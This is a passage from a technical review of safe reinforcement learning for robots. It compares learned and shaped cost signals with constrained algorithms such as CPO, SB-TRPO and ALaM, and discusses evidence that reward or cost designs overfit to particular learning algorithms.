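However, all the feedback came from a script that used the true cost, and the Goal and Push tasks needed a label for every step. For the Point robot's Goal task, the script labelled about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or nearly 8 million labels, which is more than any human evaluator could provide. The inferred cost is also a 0-or-1 signal, so RLSF supplies a missing cost specification but does little to make the cost denser.

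Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, first released in 2025, assume that the designer knows neither the cost nor its limit. The evaluator only says whether an episode has been acceptable up to a certain step. A network estimates the probability of this as a product of factors, one per step, each between 0 and 1:

P̂ₜ = f₀ × f₁ × … × fₜ.

The closer a step's factor fₜ is to 1, the less that step did to make the episode unacceptable. The cost of a step is −log fₜ, which is never negative. Low and colleagues want at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable, so they set the limit on the expected total cost to −log 0.9, or about 0.105.

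This constraint is stricter than the 90% requirement because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Suppose 95% of a policy's episodes have a predicted probability of 1 and the rest have 0.01. The average is about 0.95, which meets the requirement, but the expected cost is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23, more than twice the limit.

The non-negative costs also reflect an assumption that later actions cannot undo a violation. The predicted probability can never recover, so a step that looks dangerous keeps its cost even if the robot then steers away. RCI preserves the totals but allows negative costs, while TraCeS keeps its costs non-negative but is not exactly equivalent.

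Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with PPO-Lagrangian on 12 tasks with a hidden limit of 25. In the Circle tasks, a robot must circle an area without crossing a boundary, while in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, robots run under a speed limit. The table lists average reward, then average cost, for five of the tasks.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, true cost | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle, level 1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
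| Car Circle, level 1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

TraCeS kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost exceeded it on five. TraCeS also earned less reward on 11 of the 12. A conservative constraint could explain this pattern at least as well as a better training signal, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Labeling too many states unsafe could likewise explain RLSF's very low costs on several tasks.

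It is also unclear how much early warning TraCeS provides. Its costs were highest around the step when the episode crossed the hidden limit, and low on steps where the true cost was zero. Low and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign of accurate attribution, but a signal that stays low until the robot does something unsafe gives little early warning, which is also the weakness of an indicator cost.

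The trial with a human evaluator was small. A person labelled 100 episodes per training run according to whether the HalfCheetah robot fell over. In the final check of 30 episodes per method, TraCeS kept the robot upright in 20, compared with 15 for RLSF. In the simulated trials, fewer or noisier labels worsened results on some tasks. With a single label at the end of each episode, the cost on HalfCheetah rose to 50.8, about twice the limit.

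### Equal optima and unequal learning

A shaped cost that preserves the constraint exactly also preserves most of what makes CPO and PPO-Lagrangian behave differently. The excess over the limit is unchanged, so the multiplier λ grows at the same rate. The shaped and original totals differ only by a constant, so the true cost gradient b is also unchanged. Even with perfect estimates, the two algorithms would still move the policy in different directions.

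Shaping can only improve the estimate of the cost gradient b. If the critic had been underestimating b, the correction makes CPO less cautious and PPO-Lagrangian more cautious, and both changes are improvements. An equivalent cost can make this correction without increasing the excess, which a stricter cost cannot do.

How much shaping helps the critic depends on what the critic would have predicted without it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes Wiewiora's 2003 result that potential-based shaping is equivalent to a good choice of starting values. For a cost critic, this means starting with Φ as its estimate of future cost. The estimate is useful early in training, when the policy often drives into nearby hazards. Once the robot has learned to steer around them, its expected future cost is close to zero even beside a hazard, and the critic has to unlearn the estimate.

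Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) argue similarly in *BAMDP Shaping* that added rewards help by correcting a learner's mistaken estimates of how valuable a state is. For example, a penalty for bending a robot's joints too far helps a learner that is too optimistic about risky states. By the same reasoning, a cost that warns of hazards should help a learner that underestimates danger and could hinder one that already overestimates it.

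Experiments with rewards confirm that preserving the best policy does not guarantee good learning. Forbes and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards, using a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. They compared the plain bonus, which can change the best policy, with three methods that preserve it. One subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode, another subtracts each bonus after a delay, and the third fades the bonus out during training. None of the three outperformed the plain bonus. The result applies only partly to costs, because exploration bonuses change as the agent learns, while a cost based on distance to a hazard does not. But a shaped cost in a finite episode also needs a correction at the end, and a large correction after 1,000 steps could be hard for a critic to predict.

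When the limit is zero, exact equivalence also loses the permanent pressure that IC4SRL put on the learner, because the measured excess vanishes as soon as a batch contains no violations. A designer with a limit of 25 can reasonably keep the original constraint, but at zero a buffer may be worth some loss of reward.

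## The case for changing the algorithm and leaving the cost alone

A designer who wants a safety buffer does not have to write it into the cost. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that when any violation would be catastrophic, the limit should be zero, and researchers should build algorithms that can solve that problem. They object to positive limits because these mix the problem statement with an algorithm setting. In their experience, the amount of violation a learner needs to make progress ranges from well below 1 per episode on some tasks to about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks. It also varies with the algorithm, the network and the training settings. A limit chosen to suit the learner therefore no longer matches what the designer considers safe.

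The same reasoning applies to a cost chosen to suit the learner. If an agent trained with CPO keeps driving through hazards under a correct cost, the fault is in CPO, and changing the cost would only work around it.

### Updates for a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which CPO's recovery steps, which ignore reward, cause a permanent loss of reward. We can picture it as a robot that first chooses whether to enter a corridor and, once inside, chooses between a hazard and a goal. The best policy always enters and picks the goal.

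Let p be the probability of entering the corridor and q the probability of picking the hazard once inside, with both starting at 0.5. Without discounting, the expected cost is pq, which starts at 0.25. A recovery step lowers both p and q, so the robot learns to avoid the corridor as well as the hazard. As long as q is above zero, raising p raises the cost, so an exact version of CPO never raises p again. The robot ends up entering the corridor at most half the time, even though it almost never picks the hazard once inside. In practice, CPO estimates the cost from a batch, and a batch without violations would let it optimize reward again, so the limit on p is probably less strict.

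SB-TRPO, short for Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, has no separate recovery step. Let c* be the lowest expected cost that any policy inside the trust region can reach. The next policy solves

maximise R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ C(πₖ) − β(C(πₖ) − c*) and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

The safety bias β, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible cost reduction that each update must achieve. If the current cost is 2, the lowest reachable cost is 1.6 and β is 0.75, the next policy's cost can be at most 1.7. Some policy always meets this condition, and the update can use the rest of its permitted change to increase reward. With β = 1, the rule becomes CPO with a cost limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues prove that in a finite CMDP the exact updates converge to the lowest possible cost and, if β is below 1, to the best return among policies with that cost.

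The practical algorithm computes two steps: Δᵣ, which gains the most reward within the trust region, and Δ_c, which removes the most cost. It then takes the mixture

Δ = (1 − μ)Δᵣ + μΔ_c,

with the smallest μ that achieves the required share of the cost reduction.

In the earlier two-parameter example, the cost gradient was (1, 0), the reward gradient was (0, 1) and the longest allowed step was 0.2. Here Δᵣ is (0, 0.2) and Δ_c is (−0.2, 0), so β = 0.75 gives a step of (−0.15, 0.05), whether the cost exceeds its limit by 0.1 or by 0.5. SB-TRPO therefore gains more reward and reduces cost less than CPO after the larger excess, where CPO steps by (−0.20, 0). The reverse is true after the smaller excess, where CPO steps by (−0.10, 0.17).

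The length of the cost gradient does not affect the mixture either, so multiplying every cost by 10 changes nothing. A critic that underestimates the gradient tenfold does no harm if it gets the direction right. Wagner and colleagues use no critic in their main experiments and estimate both gradients from the totals of sampled episodes. Their updates take about 4% as long as CPO's.

Mixing the two steps can sacrifice reward. In the example, the exact solution would be (−0.15, 0.13), which reduces cost by the same amount as the mixture and gains more than twice the reward. When reward and cost conflict, the mixture can even lower reward. With a reward gradient of (0.6, 0.8), the mixture is (−0.15, 0.025) and lowers reward by 0.07, while the exact solution would raise it by about 0.02 and CPO's recovery step would lower it by 0.12. Wagner and colleagues use the mixture because the exact solution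 is numerically fragile, and they guarantee a gain in reward only when the cost-reducing step does not lower reward.

They compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using the original costs and setting the limit to zero for every algorithm that takes a limit. They ran each method with five seeds, for 20 million steps per run. The table gives average reward, average cost and the percentage of episodes without a violation for SB-TRPO and the two algorithms from the AutoCost experiments.

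| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 0.28 / 99% | 0.96 / 0.98 / 99% | 8.7 / 22 / 86% |
| Point Push | 0.43 / 8.0 / 79% | −1.6 / 5.8 / 77% | −0.47 / 27 / 59% |
| Car Push | 0.53 / 14 / 71% | −1.4 / 4.2 / 93% | −0.20 / 34 / 65% |
| Point Goal | 2.4 / 18 / 68% | −1.5 / 9.3 / 86% | 2.8 / 42 / 47% |
| Car Goal | 2.1 / 18 / 66% | −0.89 / 13 / 82% | 2.6 / 54 / 45% |
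| Hopper, speed limit | 860 / 0.0003 / 100% | 880 / 0.0 / 100% | 890 / 2.9 / 58% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 49 / 0.87 / 98% | −3.8 / 0.016 / 99% | 40 / 6.5 / 57% |

SB-TRPO earned positive reward on every task, while CPO's reward was negative on five of the seven. But SB-TRPO did not eliminate violations on the harder tasks. On Point Goal and Car Goal, about a third of its episodes contained a violation, and its average cost of 18 was not far below the usual benchmark limit of 25. On Hopper, plain CPO incurred no cost and earned slightly more reward than SB-TRPO. The original cost was evidently enough for CPO there, so the task matters as well as the algorithm.

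The comparison also favours SB-TRPO somewhat. Wagner and colleagues tried values of β between 0.6 and 0.9 before choosing 0.75 for all tasks, but they ran the other algorithms with a software library's default settings and changed only the limit.

Their measurements of update directions help explain CPO's low reward. On Car Circle, most of CPO's updates were at an angle of about 90° or more to the reward gradient, so they did not raise the predicted reward. SB-TRPO's angles were mostly between 60° and 70°. Wagner and colleagues take CPO's angles as a sign that it spent much of its training in recovery. This makes it more plausible that recovery steps also lowered CPO's reward in the AutoCost runs.

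A better update still cannot account for danger that the cost does not measure. After a batch without violations, SB-TRPO's estimated cost gradient is zero, so the algorithm takes the full reward step even if the robot has just driven along the edge of a hazard. In Car Circle, some policies that had almost eliminated violations temporarily started committing them again. Wagner and colleagues explain that this happens because the update has no measure of distance from the unsafe region. They attribute the remaining violations on the harder tasks partly to sparse costs and noisy gradients, which affect every algorithm. They recommend additional safeguards when the robot is in use.

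### A multiplier for every state

PPO-Lagrangian applies the same weight λ to a cost wherever the robot incurs it. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single weight makes a policy too cautious in safe regions and unsafe in dangerous ones. Their state-wise constraint requires the expected future cost F(s) to stay within a tolerance from every starting state s.

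Suppose a robot starts half its episodes in an open area and half in a crowded one, with a tolerance of 0.1 in each. Accepting an expected cost of x adds √x to its return in the open area and 4√x in the crowded one, where detours are longer. For a given λ, the robot does best by accepting a cost of 1/(4λ²) in the open area and 4/λ² in the crowded one.

An average cost of 0.1 requires λ ≈ 4.6, which gives the robot a cost of about 0.01 in the open area and 0.19 in the crowded one. The average meets the limit, but the cost in the crowded area is almost twice what is permitted, and the robot misses about two thirds of the extra return it could have earned in the open area. Meeting the limit exactly in both areas would require a λ of about 1.6 in the open area and 6.3 in the crowded one.

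When costs are non-negative and the limit is exactly zero, the average and state-wise constraints are equivalent. Using separate multipliers then doesn't change the problem and can only make it easier to learn.

A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so a neural network has to compute the multiplier λ(s). An earlier method, Feasible Actor-Critic, trained this network by gradient ascent, which raises λ(s) where F(s) exceeds the tolerance and lowers it elsewhere. But the states share the network's parameters, so changing λ(s) at one state also changes it at similar states.

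For example, suppose λ(s) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂, where the features (f₁, f₂) are (1, 0) at the edge of a hazard and (0.6, 0.8) at a safe spot nearby. Both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 1. An excess of 1 at the edge changes the weights to (1, 0), which raises λ to 1 at the edge and to 0.6 at the safe spot. The robot becomes needlessly cautious at the safe spot and stops visiting the edge.

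Suppose the next five updates use data only from the safe spot, where the expected cost is zero, 0.1 below the tolerance. They correctly lower λ to 0.1 there, but they also lower it to 0.7 at the edge, which is as dangerous as before. The robot may then return to the edge and restart the cycle. A single multiplier also overshoots and reacts late, but a network has the further problem of spreading each error to neighbouring states. This changes the robot's behaviour in those states, and therefore the data for the next update.

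Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, changes both the penalty and the way the network learns. Where the constraint is active, the penalty at a state is

λ(s)F(s) + (ρ/2)F(s)²,

where F(s) now stands for the expected cost above the tolerance, and ρ sets the strength of the quadratic term. The effective weight on the cost is λ(s) + ρF(s), so it rises as soon as the expected cost does. The proportional term in a PID controller has the same effect on a single multiplier.

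To train the network, ALaM first calculates a target for each sampled state,

max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0),

and then fits the network to all the targets by regression. With targets of 1 at the edge and 0 at the safe spot, the weights in the example become (1, −0.75), which match both. Data from safe states can therefore keep a high multiplier from spreading outwards from a hazard.

Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, and compared it with seven other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They ran five seeds for 4 million steps each and report that ALaM balanced reward and cost best overall. Four of the other methods were Lagrangian methods that also used SAC, which makes it easier to attribute differences to the multiplier. The versions with a single multiplier or an ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly. PID control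 reduced the oscillation but often lowered the final reward. When they kept ALaM's quadratic penalty but trained the multiplier network by gradient ascent instead of regression, oscillation increased, so the regression step contributes to the stability.

Zhang and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.1 to prevent overly cautious policies, so these experiments do not test zero violation. With an indicator cost, a state would still satisfy the constraint if the robot had a 10% chance of a single, immediate unsafe step from it. Their convergence proof also assumes that the network can represent any multiplier exactly, that return is a concave function of the policy, and that cost is a convex one. Neural network policies generally don't satisfy these conditions.

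The trained multipliers form something close to a safety margin. In plots for the Goal task, the region of high multipliers around an obstacle grows with the robot's speed, because a faster robot needs more room to brake. IC4SRL, whose network receives no motion-sensor readings, cannot represent this dependence. ALaM produced its margin from the original cost, without making the constraint stricter.

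### A budget that the policy can observe

Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds the remaining safety budget z to the policy's observations. Without discounting, the budget follows

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ.

Once z falls below zero, a fixed penalty replaces the reward, so an ordinary algorithm such as PPO can train on the enlarged problem without a multiplier.

This turns a limit on the average into a limit on every episode. The earlier policy met an average limit of 25 by spending 50 steps inside hazards in half its episodes. With a budget of 25 per episode, it would run out in each of those episodes. The policy can also adapt to the remaining budget, for example by cutting a corner when 20 units remain and taking the detour when only 1 does.

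Most of this advantage disappears when the limit is zero. The budget starts at zero and stays there until the first violation, so z gives the policy no information while the robot is still safe. Only the heavy penalty after the first violation remains, and it provides no earlier warning than an indicator cost.

Current results are poor even with a limit of 25. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained a PPO version of Sauté RL on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. It met the limit on three tasks at the easiest level, two at the middle level and one at the hardest. Unconstrained PPO met it on two, one and none, respectively. These results come from a single implementation, so they are weak evidence of what the idea could achieve with more tuning.

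### Rankings under a fixed cost

Researchers can find out how much the algorithm matters by giving many algorithms the same cost and limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf did this in *Embedding Safety into RL* (2025), comparing their method, C-TRPO, with nine others on four navigation and four locomotion tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They used five seeds and 10 million steps per run.

C-TRPO changes how CPO measures the distance between two policies. It adds a term that grows without bound as the predicted cost approaches the limit, so the trust region contains only policies that the algorithm predicts to be safe. If estimation errors push the policy over the limit, C-TRPO takes recovery steps until the cost falls to 80% of the limit.

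Milosevic and colleagues scored each method on its final cost, its final reward and its cost regret, which adds up the excess cost over all updates:

sum over k of max(0, C(πₖ) − d).

C-TRPO's reward was competitive with the best in the comparison. Unlike CPO, it was within the cost limit at the end of training, and it had less regret than the other high-reward methods. TRPO-Lagrangian, a close relative of PPO-Lagrangian, also finished within the limit but had notably more regret. P3O, which penalises excess cost with a gradually increasing weight, had very little regret but earned less reward.

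None of these results covers a limit of zero. Milosevic and colleagues divide the final cost by the limit, which is impossible if the limit is zero. C-TRPO needs room below the limit to define its trust region, and a limit of zero leaves none, so the method can do little except take recovery steps.

Wagner and colleagues trained four algorithms with cost limits of 0 and 15 to test the effect of a zero limit. The table gives their results on Point Goal. "Safe reward" is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. RCPO is an early Lagrangian method.

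| Algorithm | Safe reward, limit 0 | Episodes without violation, limit 0 | Safe reward, limit 15 | Episodes without violation, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 79% | −0.18 | 82% |
| CPO | −1.3 | 86% | 0.29 | 69% |
| RCPO | −0.01 | 85% | 1.0 | 71% |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 | 88% | 1.2 | 66% |

On the same task and with the same cost, C-TRPO had the lowest safe reward of the four algorithms at a limit of 0 and the highest at a limit of 15, so a ranking at one limit can reverse at another.

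SB-TRPO reached a safe reward of 1.6 on this task, with 68% of episodes free of violations. That is only slightly better than C-TRPO with a limit of 15, so some of SB-TRPO's advantage on the harder tasks may come from tolerating about as much cost as a well-chosen positive limit would. But SB-TRPO doesn't require the designer to find that limit for each task. A limit of 15 was far too loose on Swimmer, where fewer than 1% of the four algorithms' episodes were free of violations.

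The CRAX comparison is larger and more recent. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms and unconstrained PPO on 24 combinations of task and difficulty, for 500 million steps each and usually with ten seeds. They call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 evaluation episodes is below 25. The safe algorithm with the highest reward on a task wins it.

| Algorithm | How it handles the cost | Wins out of 24 | Tasks judged safe |
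|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Gradually increasing penalty | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Simplified form of CPO's update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjustable multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with PID control | Multiplier set by a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with costs subtracted | Fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
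| PPO with Sauté RL | Remaining budget in the observations | 1 | 25% |

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often but rarely earned the highest reward, while P3O earned the highest reward most often but exceeded the limit on more than a quarter of the tasks. The ranking also varied by type of task. FOCOPS did best on navigation and worst on several tasks in which a robot has to walk forwards.

Tomilin and colleagues did not include CPO in CRAX or test a cost limit of zero. They varied the limit only for PPO-Lagrangian, using 15, 25 and 35, and found that lowering it from 25 to 15 lost more reward than raising it from 25 to 35 gained. A policy that CRAX counts as safe may still enter a hazard in every episode, so a designer who needs zero violation cannot use the CRAX ranking to choose an algorithm.

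Ordinary training settings can also change how the algorithms rank. PPO limits how much each update may change the probability of an action. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered this limit from 0.3 to 0.1 on Point Push, the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS. An engineer whose algorithm performs poorly under a sound cost may therefore be able to fix it by adjusting the training settings, without changing the algorithm or the cost. Random variation is also large. With five seeds, the number used in both the SB-TRPO and C-TRPO comparisons, the 95% confidence interval in CRAX extended on average 22% of the mean in each direction.

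### Whether the hand design only moves

A critic can object that changing the algorithm only moves the guesswork from the cost to the algorithm. Safety Modulated Policy Optimization, a 2025 method, leaves the cost alone and weights the reward by a function of predicted future cost. Someone still has to design that function, much as He and colleagues had to design their dense costs.

The other repairs also depend on hand-chosen settings. C-TRPO needs a weight for its barrier and a threshold for ending recovery, and ALaM needs a tolerance, a maximum ρ and a growth rate for ρ. SB-TRPO has only β, but even that does not carry over perfectly between versions of the same algorithm. When Wagner and colleagues added a learned critic and kept β at 0.75, the share of Point Goal episodes without a violation fell from 68% to 51%. Raising β to 0.8 brought it back to 69%.

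Supporters can answer that none of these choices changes the definition of an unsafe state. Anyone can still read the cost, count violations and compare algorithms on the same scale. If β is too low, they can see this in the violation count. If each algorithm had its own training cost, a total of 5 could mean quite different things for different algorithms.

This answer works less well against AutoCost than against replacing the cost, because AutoCost also counts violations with the original extrinsic cost. Against AutoCost, supporters have to rely on the other difference, that IC4SRL, unlike SB-TRPO, makes the learner's constraint stricter. SB-TRPO still violates the constraint so often on the Goal tasks that a designer might reasonably accept the stricter one.

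Designers could also combine a repaired algorithm with a denser cost. If they use potential-based shaping, they need to shift the cost limit to match for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but not for SB-TRPO, because its update depends only on differences in cost between policies. Shaping would leave SB-TRPO's exact update unchanged and could make the cost gradient easier to estimate, especially in the version with a critic. Wagner and colleagues did not test this combination.

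## Whether a signal tuned on one algorithm works on another

AutoCost's search took 54.1 hours on one machine. If the resulting cost works with any constrained algorithm, engineers can run the search once per environment and share the result. If it works only with the algorithms used in the search, each new algorithm needs its own search, and the cost is one more training setting, like the safety bias β in SB-TRPO. In that case, it might be better to repair the algorithm directly. Similarly, costs that preserve the original constraint keep the feasible set correct for every algorithm, but they may not help every algorithm learn.

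### The optimal reward problem

The theory comes from work on rewards. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked whether an agent should pursue the same reward that its designer uses to judge it. They separate the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the internal reward r, which the agent maximises. If θ stands for the agent's other settings, such as how far ahead it plans, the designer wants the internal reward that solves

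maximise over r the expected objective return of an agent with reward r and settings θ.

Researchers call this the optimal reward problem. AutoCost has the same two-level structure, with a cost in place of the reward.

Sorg and colleagues claim that agents with limited computing power should often have an internal reward that differs from the designer's, and that how it should differ depends directly on the limitation. They conjecture that an agent with unlimited computing power gains nothing from a separate internal reward.

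Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird that hunts for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A bird that plans eight steps ahead can always find a route to the worm, but one that plans fewer steps often sees no reward and moves at random. The researchers gave the bird a bonus for actions it had not taken recently, and tuned the bonus separately for each planning depth. The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where the bird acts randomly under any reward, or at depth 8 and above. At the depths in between it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead.

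Other experiments in the same paper suggest that similar rewards can help agents with different limitations. A similar bonus helped a bird that could plan without limit but could not see the worm from a distance. In another task, the agent had to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line, and it was limited by the resolution at which it estimated the value of each position. The best internal reward was about −0.1 + h at every resolution, where h is the height of the tip, and it helped at all but the coarsest.

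Sorg and colleagues also moved tuned rewards between two environments. Their agent used a simplified model of the world that failed in a dark room in one environment and near a strong fan in the other. The table gives the average objective reward per step.

| Internal reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the objective reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Tuned for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
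| Tuned for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best agent for comparison | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each tuned reward worked almost as well in the other environment, because both rewards taught the agent to avoid places where its model made errors. The experiment used the same agent throughout, so it shows that a signal can carry over to a new environment when the learner's weakness stays the same, but it does not test whether the signal works for a different learner.

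### What carries over to costs

Part of this argument applies to costs without any analogy. Let F(c, A) be the designer's score for the policy that algorithm A learns with cost c, and let c_A and c_B be the best costs for algorithms A and B. For any shared cost c,

F(c, A) + F(c, B) ≤ F(c_A, A) + F(c_B, B),

because neither term on the left can exceed its counterpart on the right. The two sides are equal only if c is a best cost for both algorithms. A shared cost can therefore match two separately tuned costs but never beat them.

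When the cost limit is zero, an exact solver gains nothing from a non-negative intrinsic cost. This claim is firmer than the corresponding conjecture about unlimited agents.

The inequality does not determine how much a designer loses by using one cost for several algorithms. A designer who needs zero violations and a reasonable reward only needs a cost that is good enough for all of them. Many costs might meet that standard for both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, even if the best cost for each is different.

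The 2010 experiments apply to safe reinforcement learning only by analogy, because their agents maximise a reward and have no constraint. A constrained learner compares its total cost with a limit, so adding the same amount to every step's cost can make a problem infeasible, whereas adding it to every step's reward would change nothing if the number of steps is fixed. The agents' limitations differ too. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both learn from batches with few violations, so a warning near hazards should help both. But they respond differently to excess cost and to its scale, and a signal that corrects one algorithm's response may be useless or harmful to the other. Which effect matters more is an empirical question.

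### Thousands of rewards in a small world

The closest controlled evidence also concerns rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested whether a reward can be overfit to a learning algorithm, as a statistical model can be overfit to its training data. They call an algorithm, its settings and its environment a learning context. Let M(r, D) be the average true performance of policies trained with reward r across a set of contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to a smaller set D₁ if another reward r₂ exists such that

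M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D).

r₁ performs better than the other reward on the contexts that the designer tried, but worse across the wider range. The definition only compares the two rewards, so an overfit reward may still perform acceptably everywhere.

The test world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and a meal satisfies its hunger for one step. After a drink, it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. True performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

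Booth and colleagues chose each number from a short list and discarded functions that obviously reward the agent for drinking forever, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained agents on each one with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of every action in every state, and varied either the discount factor γ or the learning rate α. They averaged each result over ten runs.

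Comparing algorithms took more computing, so they used 107 functions that human experts had written. They trained four algorithms on each: Q-learning; DDQN, which estimates action values with a neural network; and PPO and A2C, which adjust a policy directly. For each algorithm, they ranked the functions by true performance, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Without ties, a τ of 0.25 means that two rankings put 62.5% of all pairs of functions in the same order.

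| Contexts compared | Reward functions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

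How well a reward worked with one algorithm barely predicted how well it would work with another. Results were most similar between PPO and A2C, perhaps because the two algorithms learn in similar ways, but even that similarity was modest.

The comparison of algorithms is more relevant to costs than the comparison of discount factors. Changing γ can change which policy is optimal, so a reward may fail at a new γ because it now describes a different task. The four algorithms used the same γ, and the 107 reward functions all encoded the right policy in the easier layouts. Most of the difference between the algorithms' results should therefore come from how they learn, as it does when CPO and PPO-Lagrangian receive the same cost.

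For several reasons, the correlations in this experiment may be lower than they would be for costs. Booth and colleagues summed true performance over all of training, whereas He and colleagues judged costs by the converged policy. Under the summed measure, a reward that led slowly to an excellent policy could rank below one that led quickly to a mediocre policy. Random variation between runs also lowers τ, and comparing two batches of runs with the same algorithm would show by how much. With only 107 functions, the standard error of τ is about 0.07. The results rule out strong agreement between DDQN and the other algorithms, but not weak agreement.

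One reward function gave −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. In the original runs with this function, agents trained with DDQN accumulated 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, while those trained with A2C accumulated 107. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still large and statistically significant, but it had shrunk by almost half, as one would expect when a case is chosen because its first results were so far apart.

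### Low correlation and a good shared signal

A signal can work well in several contexts even if the rankings are unrelated. If the rankings of 5,196 functions were independent, about 52 functions would be in the top tenth of any given two rankings by chance, and about five would be in the top tenth of any given three. A search over two algorithms could find one of the 52, but that function would have only a one-in-ten chance of reaching the top tenth with a third algorithm, the same as a function picked at random.

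One reward function in the gridworld was widely useful. It was the best function at the standard settings of γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, and it gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it was not, regardless of thirst. Booth and colleagues compared it with the best functions at other settings in 1,000 new runs each. The scores below are averages, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Setting changed | Winner for that setting | Winner from the standard settings |
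|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8 | 87,700 | 107,300 |
| γ = 0.5 | 98,700 | 100,700 |
| α = 0.25 | 76,700 | 53,800 |

At γ = 0.8, the reward function from the standard settings outperformed the one that had ranked first there. The first-ranked function had probably been lucky, since it was chosen from thousands on the basis of ten runs each. At γ = 0.5, the results were too close to tell which function was better. At the higher learning rate, however, the reward function from the standard settings performed about 30% worse than the one that had ranked first there. Its average rank correlation could not have been used to predict which of these settings it would carry over to.

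AutoCost used the same training settings in all its experiments, so IC4SRL might depend on a learning rate or batch size as much as on the choice of algorithm.

Another result gives a reason to test the original signal before replacing it. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the true performance measure, which gives a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. The two algorithms in each of the other five pairs had different best functions. However, the task was easy enough for all four algorithms to learn from the true measure, so the result is weak evidence about a robot that has to enter hazards to discover them.

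### Thirty experts and their rewards

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, spend up to an hour on the same task. Each participant chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and tried to train the best agent they could.

Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit their reward. Booth and colleagues used a different test here from their formal definition of overfitting. They retrained agents on all of each participant's functions using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings, and counted the submitted function as overfit if an earlier one beat it by more than 20,000 on at least one algorithm.

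This test is easy to fail because a difference of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is 4 steps out of 200 per episode, and each participant's final choice was compared with several functions on three algorithms. When the researchers instead averaged performance over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit. The lower figure is more useful to a designer who wants one signal to work reasonably well across several algorithms, but not to one who needs it to work with every algorithm.

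In 16 of 30 cases (53%), the participant's reward also failed to encode the task in at least some layouts, so even an exact solver would have learned the wrong behaviour. Most participants had judged how good each situation was in isolation, without considering how rewards add up over an episode. One gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the optimal agent stayed at the water and drank forever.

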